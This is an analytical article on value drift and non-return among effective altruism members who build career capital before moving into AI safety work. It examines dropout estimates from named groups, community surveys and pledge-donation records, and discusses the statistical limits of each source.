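# Value drift and non-return among people who build career capital outside AI safety

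## What does it mean to build career capital first and return later?

Some people who want to work on AI safety first take a job in consulting, finance, technology or academia, planning to return after a few years with better skills, more savings or better contacts. Some never do. Non-return means never taking up the impact-focused work one had planned to do afterwards, whatever the reason. A person may stop caring about the problem, keep caring but stay in the other career, or apply for years without finding an opening. Writers have mostly grouped these cases together as "value drift", which makes the few available figures hard to interpret.

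AI safety is the research, policy and supporting work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Technical researchers generally work as scientists or engineers at the major AI companies, in academia or at independent nonprofits, according to *AI safety technical research* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also lists careers in governance and policy, security, advocacy, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding", which roughly means bringing other people into the field. The research jobs can be very hard to get, and most candidates will probably need some preparation first, though 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

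Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement and community that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Members of that organisation take the 10% Pledge, a public lifetime promise to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many EA members have since gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Around 70% of some 1,850 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, as reported by Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

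Because of this history, most of the evidence about who stays and who leaves comes from EA, and it measures dropout from a community rather than non-return. Benjamin Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, defined the dropout rate as the rate at which people both stop engaging with the EA community and stop working on paths that the community considers high-impact. By this definition, a consultant who planned to move into AI policy but never leaves consulting has not dropped out as long as she keeps going to EA meetups, even though she never returns. A civil servant who lost touch with EA long ago but drafts AI safety rules, as she always meant to, has returned, but anyone working from attendance lists would count her as lost. The dropout rate could therefore be higher or lower than the non-return rate.

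### The case for a detour

80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference in the future. The guide divides it into skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", which is how long someone could live comfortably with no income.

The main example of the need to build career capital first is Kate, who went straight from university to a nonprofit and soon found she could not advance. She then went back into business for some years, and now believes she would have got further by starting there. Nonprofit leaders often also advise people to train somewhere else first. A more general argument is that people have the longest time to benefit from skills they build early. Income usually peaks in a person's forties or fifties, on average at more than double its level at 25, which suggests that most people take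 about two decades to reach their most productive years.

Even a short horizon can justify some delay. In one of the guide's examples, a person spends one year on preparation and is 30% more productive for the next four. That produces the equivalent of 5.2 years of output, against 5 for someone who starts immediately. The gain is small, and it depends on the person then doing the four years of work.

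80,000 Hours is much more skeptical of generic prestige. It argues that spending two years at Deloitte before taking a nonprofit job makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit job. It describes consulting, finance and law as often "an expensive form of procrastination", because more direct routes usually exist. Daniel Ziegler, who could already code when he left college, wrote to Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to enter safety research. He spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning with a housemate, working through 20 to 30 papers and implementing the main algorithms, and then got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. Ziegler was presumably an unusual candidate, so his case is weak evidence of how long most people need, but it shows that spending several years in another industry is not the only option.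 The guide also warns people who take a detour that it is easy to drift.

The case for building career capital first depends heavily on how often people follow through. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) gives the example of a plan to build career capital for eight years and then move into an altruistic job. The eight years may be worthwhile if people rarely lose their altruistic motivation. If they often lose it, an entry-level job at a charity has the advantage of doing some good immediately.

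### How many people are preparing for later

Among EA members, preparing to have an impact is almost as common as working full time on having one. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, added a question about respondents' main approach to doing good to the survey, which had 2,078 respondents. Building skills to have impact in the future was chosen by 26%, compared with 28.7% who were working full time on an impactful cause and 26.5% who chose effective giving. Another 8.6% worked part time on a cause, and 6.5% were not spending a significant amount of time or money on impact at the time.

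The 26% doesn't measure how many people work outside AI safety and intend to return. Nearly a quarter of respondents were students. A doctoral student in AI safety or a junior analyst at a policy institute could reasonably choose "building skills" without having left the field. A software engineer who donates 10% of her salary and hopes to change jobs in five years might well have chosen effective giving instead. The question also covered every cause, including malaria and factory farming. The survey team suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond, so the results may underrepresent people who are drifting away. Still, the answers show that deferring impact is an ordinary plan in this community, and that a large minority of its members are following it at any given time.

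### Alice

The best-known description of how such a plan fails is the story of Alice, a composite character. Savoie created her from several cases when readers asked why people had drifted, because he did not want to expose anyone he knew, and he said plainly that she was not a real person.

Alice discovers EA in her first year of college. She goes to a few events, joins the university chapter, reads the EA Forum (the community's main discussion site), takes the 10% Pledge and spends a summer as an intern at an EA organisation. The chapter suffers while she is away. She returns to a hard academic year and puts her studies ahead of reviving the group, mainly because she thinks this will help her do more good later. Late that year she starts a relationship with a clever, reasonably kind person who does not share her interest in charity. She reads less about EA, and the chapter never restarts.

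After her degree, she takes a job in consulting, which she says will give her career capital. She already senses that she is less committed to EA than she was, and she knows that her boyfriend's family would prefer a normal job to a charitable one. But she is confident she can donate. Her first few paychecks go toward moving out and getting established, and the next few go toward building six months of savings. After that, there is always another reason to wait. She ends up giving a little over 1% of her income and thinks of EA as something she did in college, like playing a sport.

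None of these steps is foolish on its own, and Savoie remarked that many of them follow traditional EA advice. Savings provide runway, and consulting was a standard recommendation for building career capital. But he gave Alice no particular cause to work on and no date for coming back, so she never decides against returning.

The story doesn't show how common people like Alice are. Savoie chose and combined the cases himself to illustrate a pattern he already believed in, having found that about half of the EA acquaintances he had tracked were less involved five years later. At least one reader replied that many parts of the story resembled their own life. That reader was still donating about 15% of their income, some $30,000 a year, and spending about 20 hours a week on EA projects. In college, they had expected to be giving about $100,000 a year by then, or working 60-hour weeks in the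 field. They had not dropped out, but they had fallen well short of their original plan and acknowledged this without regret, writing "I just chose a different life."

### What an outsider cannot see

Suppose a friend from the old chapter looks Alice up ten years later and finds that she does not come to events and has a job with no obvious connection to EA. At least five different histories would fit these facts.

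Alice's values may have changed, so that she no longer cares much about the welfare of strangers or future people. Or she may have kept her values but lost the motivation to act on them, worn down by long hours and a social circle where nobody talks about such things. She may also have wanted to return but failed to find a job, which could happen even if she hadn't changed at all, because AI safety roles are hard to get.

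She may also have changed her mind after thinking it over, concluding that the case for AI risk was weaker than she had believed or that she had stronger obligations to other people. One of Savoie's critics imagined someone who cuts their giving from 50% to about 10% after starting a family, and guessed that this person would still think EA important but consider their spouse and children morally more important. Such a person might not think they had made a mistake, and their younger self might have agreed.

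Finally, Alice may be doing useful work that her friend does not recognise, because she does it outside the community. Darius Meissner says in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* that a person who leaves EA but keeps effective help for others among their top priorities may not have drifted at all. *The EA movement's values are drifting* argues that, as the movement's own priorities shift, some people may leave it to stay true to their values.

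The table sets each history against the two quantities, using Todd's definition of dropout.

| What happened to Alice | Has she dropped out of EA? | Has she failed to return? |
|---|---|---|
| Her values changed | Probably, once she has left both the community and its kind of work | Yes |
| She lost her motivation | Perhaps only partly, if she still gives or attends a little | Yes |
| She found no job | Often not, since she may remain an active member | Yes |
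| She changed her mind on reflection | Depends on what she does now | Yes, as measured by the original plan |
| She does useful work elsewhere | No, although surveys are likely to miss her | No, if it is the work she had planned |

Observers sometimes wrongly conclude that a person's values have drifted. Denise Melchin, an EA member, wrote in a comment on Savoie's post that after she had a baby, people around her in EA kept assuming she no longer cared about having a high impact. She found this insulting and pointed out that the assumption could be self-fulfilling. The community often shares opportunities by word of mouth, and people don't mention openings to someone they believe has lost interest.

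### The dispute over "value drift"

The term "value drift" came from AI safety writing in the online rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with EA. There it presumably referred to an AI system whose goals shift as it modifies itself. EA writers applied it to people, usually in a narrow sense. Savoie used it to mean a loss of motivation to act altruistically and explicitly excluded a change of cause. By that definition, someone who spends five years preparing for AI safety and then joins a malaria charity has not drifted, even though their plan to work on AI safety has failed.

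*Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (Jurczyk, 2019), a thesis based on interviews with 18 EA members, distinguishes several kinds of value change. In a condensed version for the EA Forum, Marisa Jurczyk calls a change "hierarchical" when a person keeps a value but gives it higher or lower priority, and "transformative" when the person loses a value altogether or gains a new one. Alice's change looks hierarchical for most of the story, because she never rejects EA but keeps putting other things first. Jurczyk also separates abstract values, such as happiness or the absence of suffering, from concrete ones, such as animal welfare or the prevention of existential risk. The person who left AI safety for malaria has changed a concrete value but kept the abstract one beneath it, so the move is a loss to AI safety but perhaps not to the world.

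Both distinctions apply only when a value has changed. Meissner used a separate term, lifestyle drift, for changes in circumstances, such as a bigger house or a more expensive way of living, that make it harder for people to act on values they still have. Melchin objected to the phrase "value drift" for a similar reason. She thought it implied that people had come to care less about their values, when Savoie's data fitted equally well with people who cared as much as ever but found it harder to act. She argued that the two groups need very different responses.

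Savoie agreed with her about the responses. He offered to distinguish "value change" from "action change", and defended the catch-all by arguing that a change in values would probably lead to a change in action over time. Melchin thought people usually act differently first and then infer their values from their actions. She cited Alice as an example, and the story does read that way, since Alice stops reading, stops organising and takes the consulting job well before she stops thinking of herself as an EA.

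In *Against value drift*, Toon Alfrink blames most departures on changed incentives. One commenter on the post, who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, had noticed that extreme inequality no longer frustrated them as it once had, and felt that "value drift" described this well. Another replied that the first commenter's values must be intact, because otherwise the change would not worry them. The first then asked whether someone who stops donating to the global poor still values their welfare as much. They did not settle the question, which may be partly about vocabulary. A person's regret is some evidence that a value has survived, but the longer they go without acting on it, the less useful that evidence is to anyone who was counting on their help.

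Todd avoided the argument by not defining value drift and instead estimating the dropout rate, a more neutral measure. He also set aside whether people had dropped out for good or bad reasons. Dropouts can therefore be counted, since an observer can check whether someone still takes part and what job they do without guessing at their motives. But the count doesn't distinguish people who stopped caring from people who gave up after many rejected applications.

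## How many committed people dropped out in the groups that were followed by name?

The closest thing to a direct count comes from a few small groups, in which someone who knew the members went through their names and judged who was still involved. The share who had dropped out ranges from zero to almost two-thirds, and much of that spread comes from differences in what counted as leaving. None of the groups consisted of people who had taken an outside job and planned to return, so the counts are only indirect evidence about non-return.

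### Savoie's acquaintances

Savoie, writing in 2018, started with people he had met during his first year in EA, about five years earlier. He kept those who would have called themselves EAs for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking the 10% Pledge or running a local group. He excluded anyone he hadn't stayed in touch with well enough to know what had become of them. That left 38 people, whom he knew from working at four EA organisations and living in four countries.

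Savoie sorted them into "50% donors" and "10% donors", labels that describe dedication and only loosely reflect money. Someone who worked long hours at an EA organisation and made most life decisions with EA as the top priority counted as a "50% donor" regardless of how much they gave, while someone who ran a chapter but put other things first counted as a "10% donor". After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the top group and 8 of the 22 in the lower group were still at about the same level, and nobody had moved up. Savoie ignored small changes, such as a fall from 50% to 40%.

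By these counts, 44% of the top group and 64% of the lower group had become less involved. His post, however, says that the more dedicated people drifted less, "~30% vs ~60%". The 60% roughly fits his data, but the 30% does not. It may be the share of the top group who moved down one level, which was about 31%, but he did not explain it. The gap between 44% and 64% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

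The 44% is also easy to misread as the share who left EA, as the commenter Pablo Stafforini did at first. When another commenter asked where the seven had gone, Savoie answered that he had not broken the data down that way, but a quick look suggested about 75% had moved from the top group to the lower one. That is about five of the seven, so only about two of the original 16 left altogether. The lower group's figure can't be corrected in the same way, because Savoie had no category beneath it, so someone like Alice, who still gives 1%, would count the same as someone who had cut all ties.

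One commenter counted five acquaintances who had left EA completely after at least six months. Three were as altruistic as before and had left because they disliked the social atmosphere or thought EA was ineffective. The other two had become less altruistic.

### Groups with an older list of names

Savoie could count only people he was still in touch with. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked for groups with a membership list from the time, so that people who later fell out of contact would still be counted.

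The oldest list was the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and other programmes for the community. In 2018 an anonymous commenter on Savoie's post looked up the 17 members in public sources and judged that about three-quarters were still highly dedicated after six and a half years. The commenter marked the other four "unknown". One of those four was back working at CEA by January 2022, so it is risky to count people as dropouts because their status is unknown.

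The list is also small enough that one person can noticeably change the estimated dropout rate. In April 2020 Todd wrote that nothing had changed in two years, which put the recent rate at about zero. Michelle Hutchinson, who was on the list herself, replied that one member no longer really identified with EA, and that this made the rate more like 5% a year. In his review a few months later, Todd judged that nine years on, three of the 17 had dropped out and another two were less involved, and he put the recent rate at about 3% a year.

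One reader found the loss of a quarter of this team more alarming than the loss of half of the ordinary members, since founders must be unusually committed. Hutchinson disagreed, writing that in 2011 they had all been students and volunteers, and that getting on the list took about five hours a week for about a year.

Todd's largest named group was the 69 people on the attendance list of a weekend retreat that CEA held in 2014. He and several colleagues went over the names using what they already knew, then checked 80,000 Hours' records for the unclear cases. They counted people as still involved if they were doing something at least as demanding as keeping the 10% Pledge. After six years, about 10 of the 69, or 14%, had dropped out.

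Almost all of the losses were among people who had been newer or less engaged in 2014. None of the 14 people listed as staff had clearly dropped out, and one of the 24 listed as speakers had. The dropout rate is 20% excluding the speakers, and would be close to 30% excluding the staff as well.

Two of the 14 staff were no longer working at EA organisations. Todd thought they would still be interested in high-impact roles in the future, so he recorded them as less involved, "though not clearly in a permanent way". The group lost no one if both later took such a role, but if neither did, two of the 14 failed to return, even though they might never be counted as dropouts.

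Todd also checked the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had rated most significant, 16 under its current system and about 11 under an older one. None had dropped out. But on average, 80,000 Hours had been counting these changes for only about two years, and Todd acknowledged that people are unlikely to leave so soon after changing jobs. These people had also already made the move that someone building career capital elsewhere is still putting off, so their record is weak evidence of whether such a person will eventually make that move.

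A slightly later count, *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021), followed more people for less time. It started with 129 people who had said they worked for an EA organisation when they applied to an online conference in 2020. About 70% reappeared in CEA's records the following year, though reading one EA Forum post while logged in was enough to count. The analyst checked the rest individually, using LinkedIn and staff pages, and found six who seemed to have left without taking another EA job.

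### How much a count of 14 or 16 people can show

Small samples leave a wide range of possible dropout rates. An exact 95% interval for Savoie's 7 of 16 runs from 20% to 70%, so his result does not establish whether most dedicated people keep their level of involvement.

None of the 14 retreat staff dropped out within six years, but the 95% confidence interval for their dropout rate runs from 0% to 23%. If each had a probability *p* of dropping out, the chance of seeing no dropouts would be (1 − *p*)<sup>14</sup>, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 23%. Even a dropout rate of one in five would not make the result very surprising.

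The groups were also followed for different lengths of time, from one year to nine. If people leave at a constant rate, a five-year dropout rate *D* corresponds to an annual rate of 1 − (1 − *D*)<sup>1/5</sup>. For example, if 20% leave over five years, the share remaining is 0.8, whose fifth root is 0.956, so about 4.4% leave each year. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is slightly too low because each year's losses come from a smaller group. Conversely, an annual rate of 5% adds up to about 23% over five years.

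The table puts all the groups on a five-year basis in this way.

| Group | Lost | Followed for | Five-year rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50% donors", any large fall in involvement | 7 of 16 | 5 years | 44% (20–70%) |
| "50% donors", left entirely | about 2 of 16 | 5 years | 13% (2–38%) |
| "10% donors", any large fall in involvement | 14 of 22 | 5 years | 64% (41–83%) |
| CEA's 2011 team | 3 of 17 | 9 years | 10% (2–27%) |
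| 2014 retreat, everyone | about 10 of 69 | 6 years | 12% (6–21%) |
| 2014 retreat, speakers | 1 of 24 | 6 years | 3% (0–18%) |
| 2014 retreat, staff | 0 of 14 | 6 years | 0% (0–20%) |
| 80,000 Hours' top career changers | 0 of about 27 | about 2 years | 0% (0–29%) |
| Staff of EA organisations, 2020–21 | 6 of 129 | about 1 year | 21% (8–40%) |

None of the career changers dropped out, but they were followed for only two years, so this result is compatible with a five-year dropout rate of more than a quarter. The last row gives only weak support to Todd's earlier estimate of 20% over five years for people at about this level of engagement. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* describes the two results as almost identical, at 95.3% and 95.6% retained per year, but six departures could easily have been three or ten, and the interval includes five-year rates from 8% to 40%. By the same analysis,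 detecting a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90%, which would double the dropout rate, would take 185 people.

These intervals account only for sampling error. They rest on the assumptions that each group is a random sample of a larger population and that whoever did the counting classified everyone correctly, and neither is true here.

Matt Lerner pooled the samples in a comment on Todd's review, using a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows each group to have a different underlying rate and estimates the average of those rates. He estimated a five-year dropout rate of about 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Todd objected that the groups were too different to combine, and suggested analysing the highly engaged ones separately. Lerner replied that the method was meant for groups that differ, but admitted that he should not have called 23% the "true" rate. When he added engagement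 to the model, the estimated dropout rate was 21 percentage points lower with high engagement in one version and 31 points lower in another.

Lerner's conclusion that dropout would almost certainly be below 40% at any level of engagement seems too strong. His interval describes the average across groups, and a single group can be well above the average, as Savoie's "10% donors" may have been. Pooling the samples also can't remove an error they share, and nearly all of them relied on insiders to decide who had left.

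### Todd's estimates, and the 70% who stay for a whole career

Todd used his judgement to combine the samples into four estimates, which he described as not especially robust. In *Retention in EA*, West (2021) converted them into expected years of involvement by assuming a constant annual rate.

| Level of engagement | Leaving over five years | Leaving per year | Expected years of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
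| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated (about 500 people) | 10% | 2.1% | 45 |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged | 20% | 4.4% | 22 |
| Enthusiastic but not very socially integrated | 30% | 6.9% | 14 |
| Pledge members with little other involvement | 40% | 9.7% | 9 |

The estimates may count people who reduced their involvement as well as people who left. Todd introduces them as rates of decreasing involvement but calls them dropout rates when he extends them to later years, and West copied them as dropout rates. If the estimates include both groups, complete departures would be rarer than the table suggests.

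Todd gave the most weight to the retreat speakers and estimated that about 7% of them had left or become less involved. He raised this to 10% for the top group, partly because he expected the wider group to be less integrated than the speakers and partly because people in general tend to become less active in social causes as they age.

He also expected dropout to slow down. He argued that someone who has been involved for ten years is much less likely to leave in the next year than someone who joined last year. The early departures in several of the samples fit this. He guessed that the rate in years five to ten would be 50–75% of the rate in the first five years, and he had no data for anything after ten years.

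His figure for a whole career depends on this slowdown. As an illustration, he supposed that 10% of the most engaged people leave in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% between years 10 and 30. That totals 32%, leaving 68%, which he rounded to 70%.

Todd first put the expected length of involvement at roughly 20 years. A commenter called Larks checked the sum by placing each group of leavers at the middle of its period and giving everyone else a full career of 40 years:

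0.10 × 2.5 + 0.07 × 7.5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.68 × 40 ≈ 31 years

Todd then changed his figure to 30. The result led him to think that the most engaged people will have much of their impact through work they do more than 15 years from now, whereas he had previously assumed that a typical member would stay for less than half a career. This favours investing in career capital, at least for the most engaged people.

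But the calculation assumes no one leaves in the last ten years, and the 15% for years 10 to 30 is a guess. If people kept leaving at the initial rate of 10% every five years, only 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, would still be involved after 40 years. So more than a third of the 70% comes from the assumption that dropout slows. That is plausible, but most EA members were under 35 when Todd wrote, and he was unsure what would happen when more of them had children, bought houses and started saving for retirement.

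### Who did the judging, and what counted as staying

Savoie expected his sample to understate dropout, because he tended to make friends with dedicated people and drift apart from those who left. Starting from an attendance list avoids that problem, but the judges still knew many of the people they were judging. Todd was a member of the 2011 team, and 80,000 Hours' staff assessed people whose career changes counted towards the organisation's record of success. Knowing people makes it easier to find out what they are doing, but judges may also be generous in doubtful cases, such as when a former colleague says they might come back.

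Twelve of the 14 retreat staff and 20 of the 24 speakers had jobs at EA organisations in 2020, which made the judging easier because Todd's team could treat those jobs as proof that they had stayed. Such jobs are weaker evidence of motivation, since a person can keep a job at a charity for the salary or the colleagues. Relying on them also tends to favour people whose work the community can easily see. A commenter, MichaelA, pointed out that it is much harder to get data on EA members in government, academia or AI companies. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that none of the counts would have treated such people as dropouts if they had taken the job to have a large social impact, unless the choice seemed "horribly misguided". That rule is fair, but applying it requires the judges to know why somebody took a job.

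The low bar for counting as having stayed matters most for people planning a detour. AGB, commenting on West's post, noted that someone who starts out far more engaged than a typical pledge member can do much less than before and still not count as having dropped out. Someone from the 2014 retreat who went into finance and never came back would have passed Todd's test by giving 10% of her salary. The people on the list who come closest to non-return are those who went from planning an EA career to only keeping the pledge. Todd wrote that their number was "somewhat higher" than the number of dropouts, but he did not count them.

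### After the collapse of FTX

Todd's estimates were conditional on EA continuing in roughly its current form. He warned that the community had not yet had a major scandal, and that many people might leave when one came. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors and its best-known example of taking a lucrative job to give the money away.

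EA continued, although it shrank for a time. The EA newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150 a month, according to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff report that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. These totals mix newcomers with long-standing members, so they could have grown in 2025 even if many long-standing members left.

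Nobody seems to have published a recount of the named groups since then. In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, Todd still considered his figures the best available on community dropout. The 80,000 Hours (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025 focuses on arrivals, such as the 142 people the organisation knows found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. Todd's 2014 attendance list would be a good place to start a recount. It would now cover twelve years, including the FTX collapse, and many of the people on it will have reached the age at which he was least sure what would happen.

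## What do community surveys and pledge records show about who stays?

Surveys and pledge records cover thousands of people, while the named groups covered a few dozen each. But in most of this work, researchers don't check what happened to individual members, so someone who has changed email address or stopped logging donations counts the same as someone who has left. Published estimates of the share who stay range from 15% to about 95%. This is partly because they cover different groups and periods, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers could observe.

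### Two answers from one survey

Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* estimates retention from several years of the survey in two ways. The first matches encrypted email addresses, which respondents could choose to give. Of the people who identified as EAs and gave an address in the 2015 survey, 16% gave the same address in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27% gave it again in 2018.

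These figures probably understate how many people stayed in EA, because they don't fit a steady loss. For 16% to remain after two years, 40% would have to stay each year (0.4² = 0.16), which would leave only about 6% after three. The actual figure after three years was 15%. More likely, most of the missing people had used a different address or not taken another survey, and some who skipped 2017 came back in 2018. Wildeford also thought the matched figures were too low because people change addresses. In his conclusion, he describes the 16% as retention after four to five years, although the gaps between the surveys were two and three years.

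Address matching is probably least reliable for people who build career capital outside AI safety. A student who signs up with a university address and then joins a consulting firm may lose that address at the point when an observer would want to know whether she is still involved.

Wildeford's second method compared the number of people who took each earlier survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined EA early enough to have taken it, so it required no matching. For the 2014 and 2015 surveys, the 2018 number was smaller, which suggested that about 60% of members were still around after four to five years.

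This comparison is accurate only if the surveys reach the same share of the community each time. If *R* is the true share who stay, the method actually measures

*R* × (share of members who take the later survey ÷ share who took the earlier one).

Wildeford pointed out that comparing surveys from different years can overstate retention, because early members who first take the survey in a later year make up for others who have left. Suppose 1,000 people had joined by 2014 and half of them took that year's survey. By 2018, 500 of the 1,000 have left, and 60% of the rest take the survey. Comparing those 300 respondents with the original 500 gives a retention rate of 60%, when the true rate is 50%. The comparison can also understate retention if the later survey reaches a smaller share of members. Nobody knows how large the EA community is, so nobody can calculate the correction.

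Even so, Wildeford considered the cohort comparison the more accurate of the two, which seems right. A loss of 40% over four and a half years is about 11% a year, close to Todd's estimate for pledge members with little other involvement. That rate is believable for a group that includes anyone willing to fill in the survey.

### Forecasts and disappearances since 2022

More recent surveys also ask people whether they expect to stay. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely they were to still be involved in EA in three years, assuming the community still existed in roughly its current form. Most (85.9%) thought it likely, 9.4% put the chances at about even, and 4.7% thought it unlikely. Highly engaged respondents were somewhat more confident than the rest.

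These answers overstate future retention, mainly because people who have already left do not take the survey, and people who are partly disengaged are less likely to take it. "Likely" is also far from certain. If the people who chose it had an 80% chance of staying on average, and half of the even-odds group stayed, only about 74% of all respondents would still be involved after three years. The question also excludes the possibility that the community itself changes or collapses, which is one reason people might leave.

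A discussion of the same survey produced a very different figure. A reader wondered whether left-wing members had quit after EA's recent scandals, so the survey team tried to trace 2022 respondents in the 2024 data, using their logins and email addresses. The team's counts, which it broke down by political view, add up to 2,469 untraced people out of 3,199, or 77%. Yet in 2022, 84.1% of respondents had thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years.

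The 77% figure is far too pessimistic because the 2024 survey was much smaller than the 2022 one. It had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer, and just over 90% of them had logged in or given an address. Even if none of them were newcomers, the team could have traced only about 60% of the 2022 group. Some of the missing people had certainly left, and part of the fall in responses may reflect a smaller community. Others skipped the survey or used a different address, and nobody has established how many people did each.

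Impatience with surveys may partly explain why some people couldn't be traced. Of the 187 people who stopped before reaching the politics question in 2022, 97% were untraceable two years later, compared with 76% of everyone else. However, people who were losing interest in EA may also have been more likely to abandon the questionnaire.

Between these two surveys, Rethink Priorities ran a smaller one of 398 people from December 2023 to early January 2024, partly to see how the community had changed after the collapse of FTX. Compared with a year earlier, 39% said they were at least slightly less engaged, 31% reported no change and 29% were more engaged. The gap between the less and more engaged groups was ten percentage points, but could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 18.

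This 39% does not measure the effect of FTX's collapse. The comparison year began several weeks after the collapse, so someone who pulled back immediately and stayed at that level would have reported no change. The figure also includes people who were only slightly less engaged, perhaps because they had a new job or a baby.

Far fewer respondents reported anything close to leaving than reported reduced involvement. Of the 398 people in the sample, 4.3% (about 17) had stopped working on any EA projects, 5.5% (about 22) had stopped attending EA events and 2.5% (about 10) had stopped donating. The survey team recruited mostly by emailing earlier respondents and posting on the EA Forum, so it would have missed many people who had cut their ties completely.

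About 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its ideas or projects, by far the most common change. Anyone who counts community activity might see these people as less involved even if their work had not changed.

### The one automatic count that somebody checked

CEA's 2021 retention count, described in the previous section, shows how inaccurate automatic matching can be. CEA had recently moved its conference applications, forum and donation site to a single login, so people were easier to track than in the EA Survey. The analyst checked whether the staff of EA organisations and several larger groups from 2020 appeared in the records for the first part of 2021.

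Of 1,091 people who had attended an online conference, 56% reappeared. The rate was similar, at 58%, for the 568 attendees who said they had taken significant action, such as changing career or taking the 10% Pledge. It was 68% for 2,347 people who had read the Forum while logged in, close to the 70% for EA staff.

Of the 39 staff who were missing after about a year (the other 30%), only six seemed to have left. Sixteen still had the job they had listed, five had moved to another EA job, and eight were people the analyst knew to be still involved. Three had never been employees, and one could not be found. About 85% of the apparent losses were therefore errors or unknowns.

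That proportion may not hold for the other groups. Staff are unusually committed, and their employers often list them on a website, whereas a student who attended one online conference may well have lost interest and would be hard to look up. But the check shows that an automatic match rate can be a poor guide to who stayed, even over a single year and with a shared login. The matching of 2022 and 2024 survey respondents covered two years and relied on people choosing to fill in a questionnaire again.

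### Pledge members, from 74% to 30%

The 10% Pledge offers a longer record, because members can log their donations with Giving What We Can each year. Retention was about 74% after five years in the early data and about 30% in a recent evaluation, but these figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show a decline.

The 74% comes from Giving What We Can's 2014 analysis, as quoted by Wildeford. Each year 1.7% of members left and another 4.7% went silent, meaning they had not answered the organisation's roughly annual messages for two years. Giving What We Can estimated that 5.8% stopped donating each year, presumably assuming that some silent members were still giving. At that rate, 74% would still be donating after five years.

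The retention estimate depends on assumptions about the silent members. For its 2015 fundraising prospectus, Giving What We Can used a lower annual attrition rate of 4.8%, combining the 1.7% who left with the 3.1% who went silent and stopped giving. This implies 78% retention after five years. If everyone who went silent had stopped giving, the figure would be 72%.

All of these figures are probably too high. Wildeford noted that the 74% comes from extending a single year's rate over five years. The membership was also growing quickly, so many members had joined too recently to have been silent for two years. Staying in touch is also a fairly weak sign that a person is still giving 10%.

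Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* looked at donations directly and gave a much less certain estimate. Of the 386 members who had joined before 2014, 173 (45%) either logged enough donations to show they had kept their pledge that year or confirmed that they had. This figure counts everyone without enough data as having failed. Among the 200 who had logged both income and donations, 80% had kept their pledge. The review treated 45% and 80% as the lower and upper ends of a range, since members who keep the pledge are probably more willing to report.

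It also contains a little evidence about people whose earnings rise. Fifteen members listed as students had logged incomes above $30,000, so they had probably started proper jobs, and 11 of them had kept the pledge. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out anyone who got a job and stopped logging their income.

The figure of about 30% comes from Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, and it is the share of members who log any donation at all. Whitfield pooled members who had joined between 2013 and 2023 and fitted a curve to the share who did so *t* years after taking the pledge:

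*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52<sup>*t*</sup>

The share starts at 59.4% and falls towards a floor of 27.8%, closing 48% of the remaining gap each year. It is 44% after one year, 36% after two, 32% after three and 29% after five. The curve fits ten years of data well, but Whitfield warned that the floor might not hold beyond ten years or for the newest members.

More than 40% of members logged no donations even in their first year. They make up over half of the 71% missing from the records at year five, and they can hardly have drifted away from a giving habit they never recorded. Some never started giving, others may have had little income, and others gave without logging it. The share of members logging donations fell by about half between the first year and year five, which describes the decline better than the year-five share of 30% alone.

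Members do seem to have become less likely to log donations, though. The cohort tables in Giving What We Can's review show that 223 of the 386 members who joined before 2014, or 58%, logged a donation for that year. In 2023, about 35% of those who had pledged before that year did so. The difference remains among members at a similar stage. Of 100 members who joined in 2011, 54 logged a donation three years later, while Whitfield's curve gives 32% for more recent members. The early members may have been more committed, or the organisation may have followed up with them more persistently when there were only a few hundred of them.

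A year with no logged donation is weak evidence that someone has left. In the same 2011 group, 51 people logged a donation in 2012, 59 in 2013 and 54 in 2014, so at least eight people who logged nothing in 2012 logged a donation in 2013.

Giving What We Can's most recent evaluation, the *2025 Impact evaluation* (published in June 2026), concluded that people were leaving the pledge faster than the organisation had previously estimated, so the curve above is probably too optimistic. Members who stayed gave more over time, which kept the estimated lifetime donations of an average new member at roughly $100,000. An organisation that tracked only donations could easily miss how many people had stopped.

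### Failing to report and failing to give

Members promise to give, but reporting donations is voluntary. Several have written on the EA Forum that they have kept the pledge for years without logging what they gave. Most members don't report, and the records don't show how many of them have also kept the pledge.

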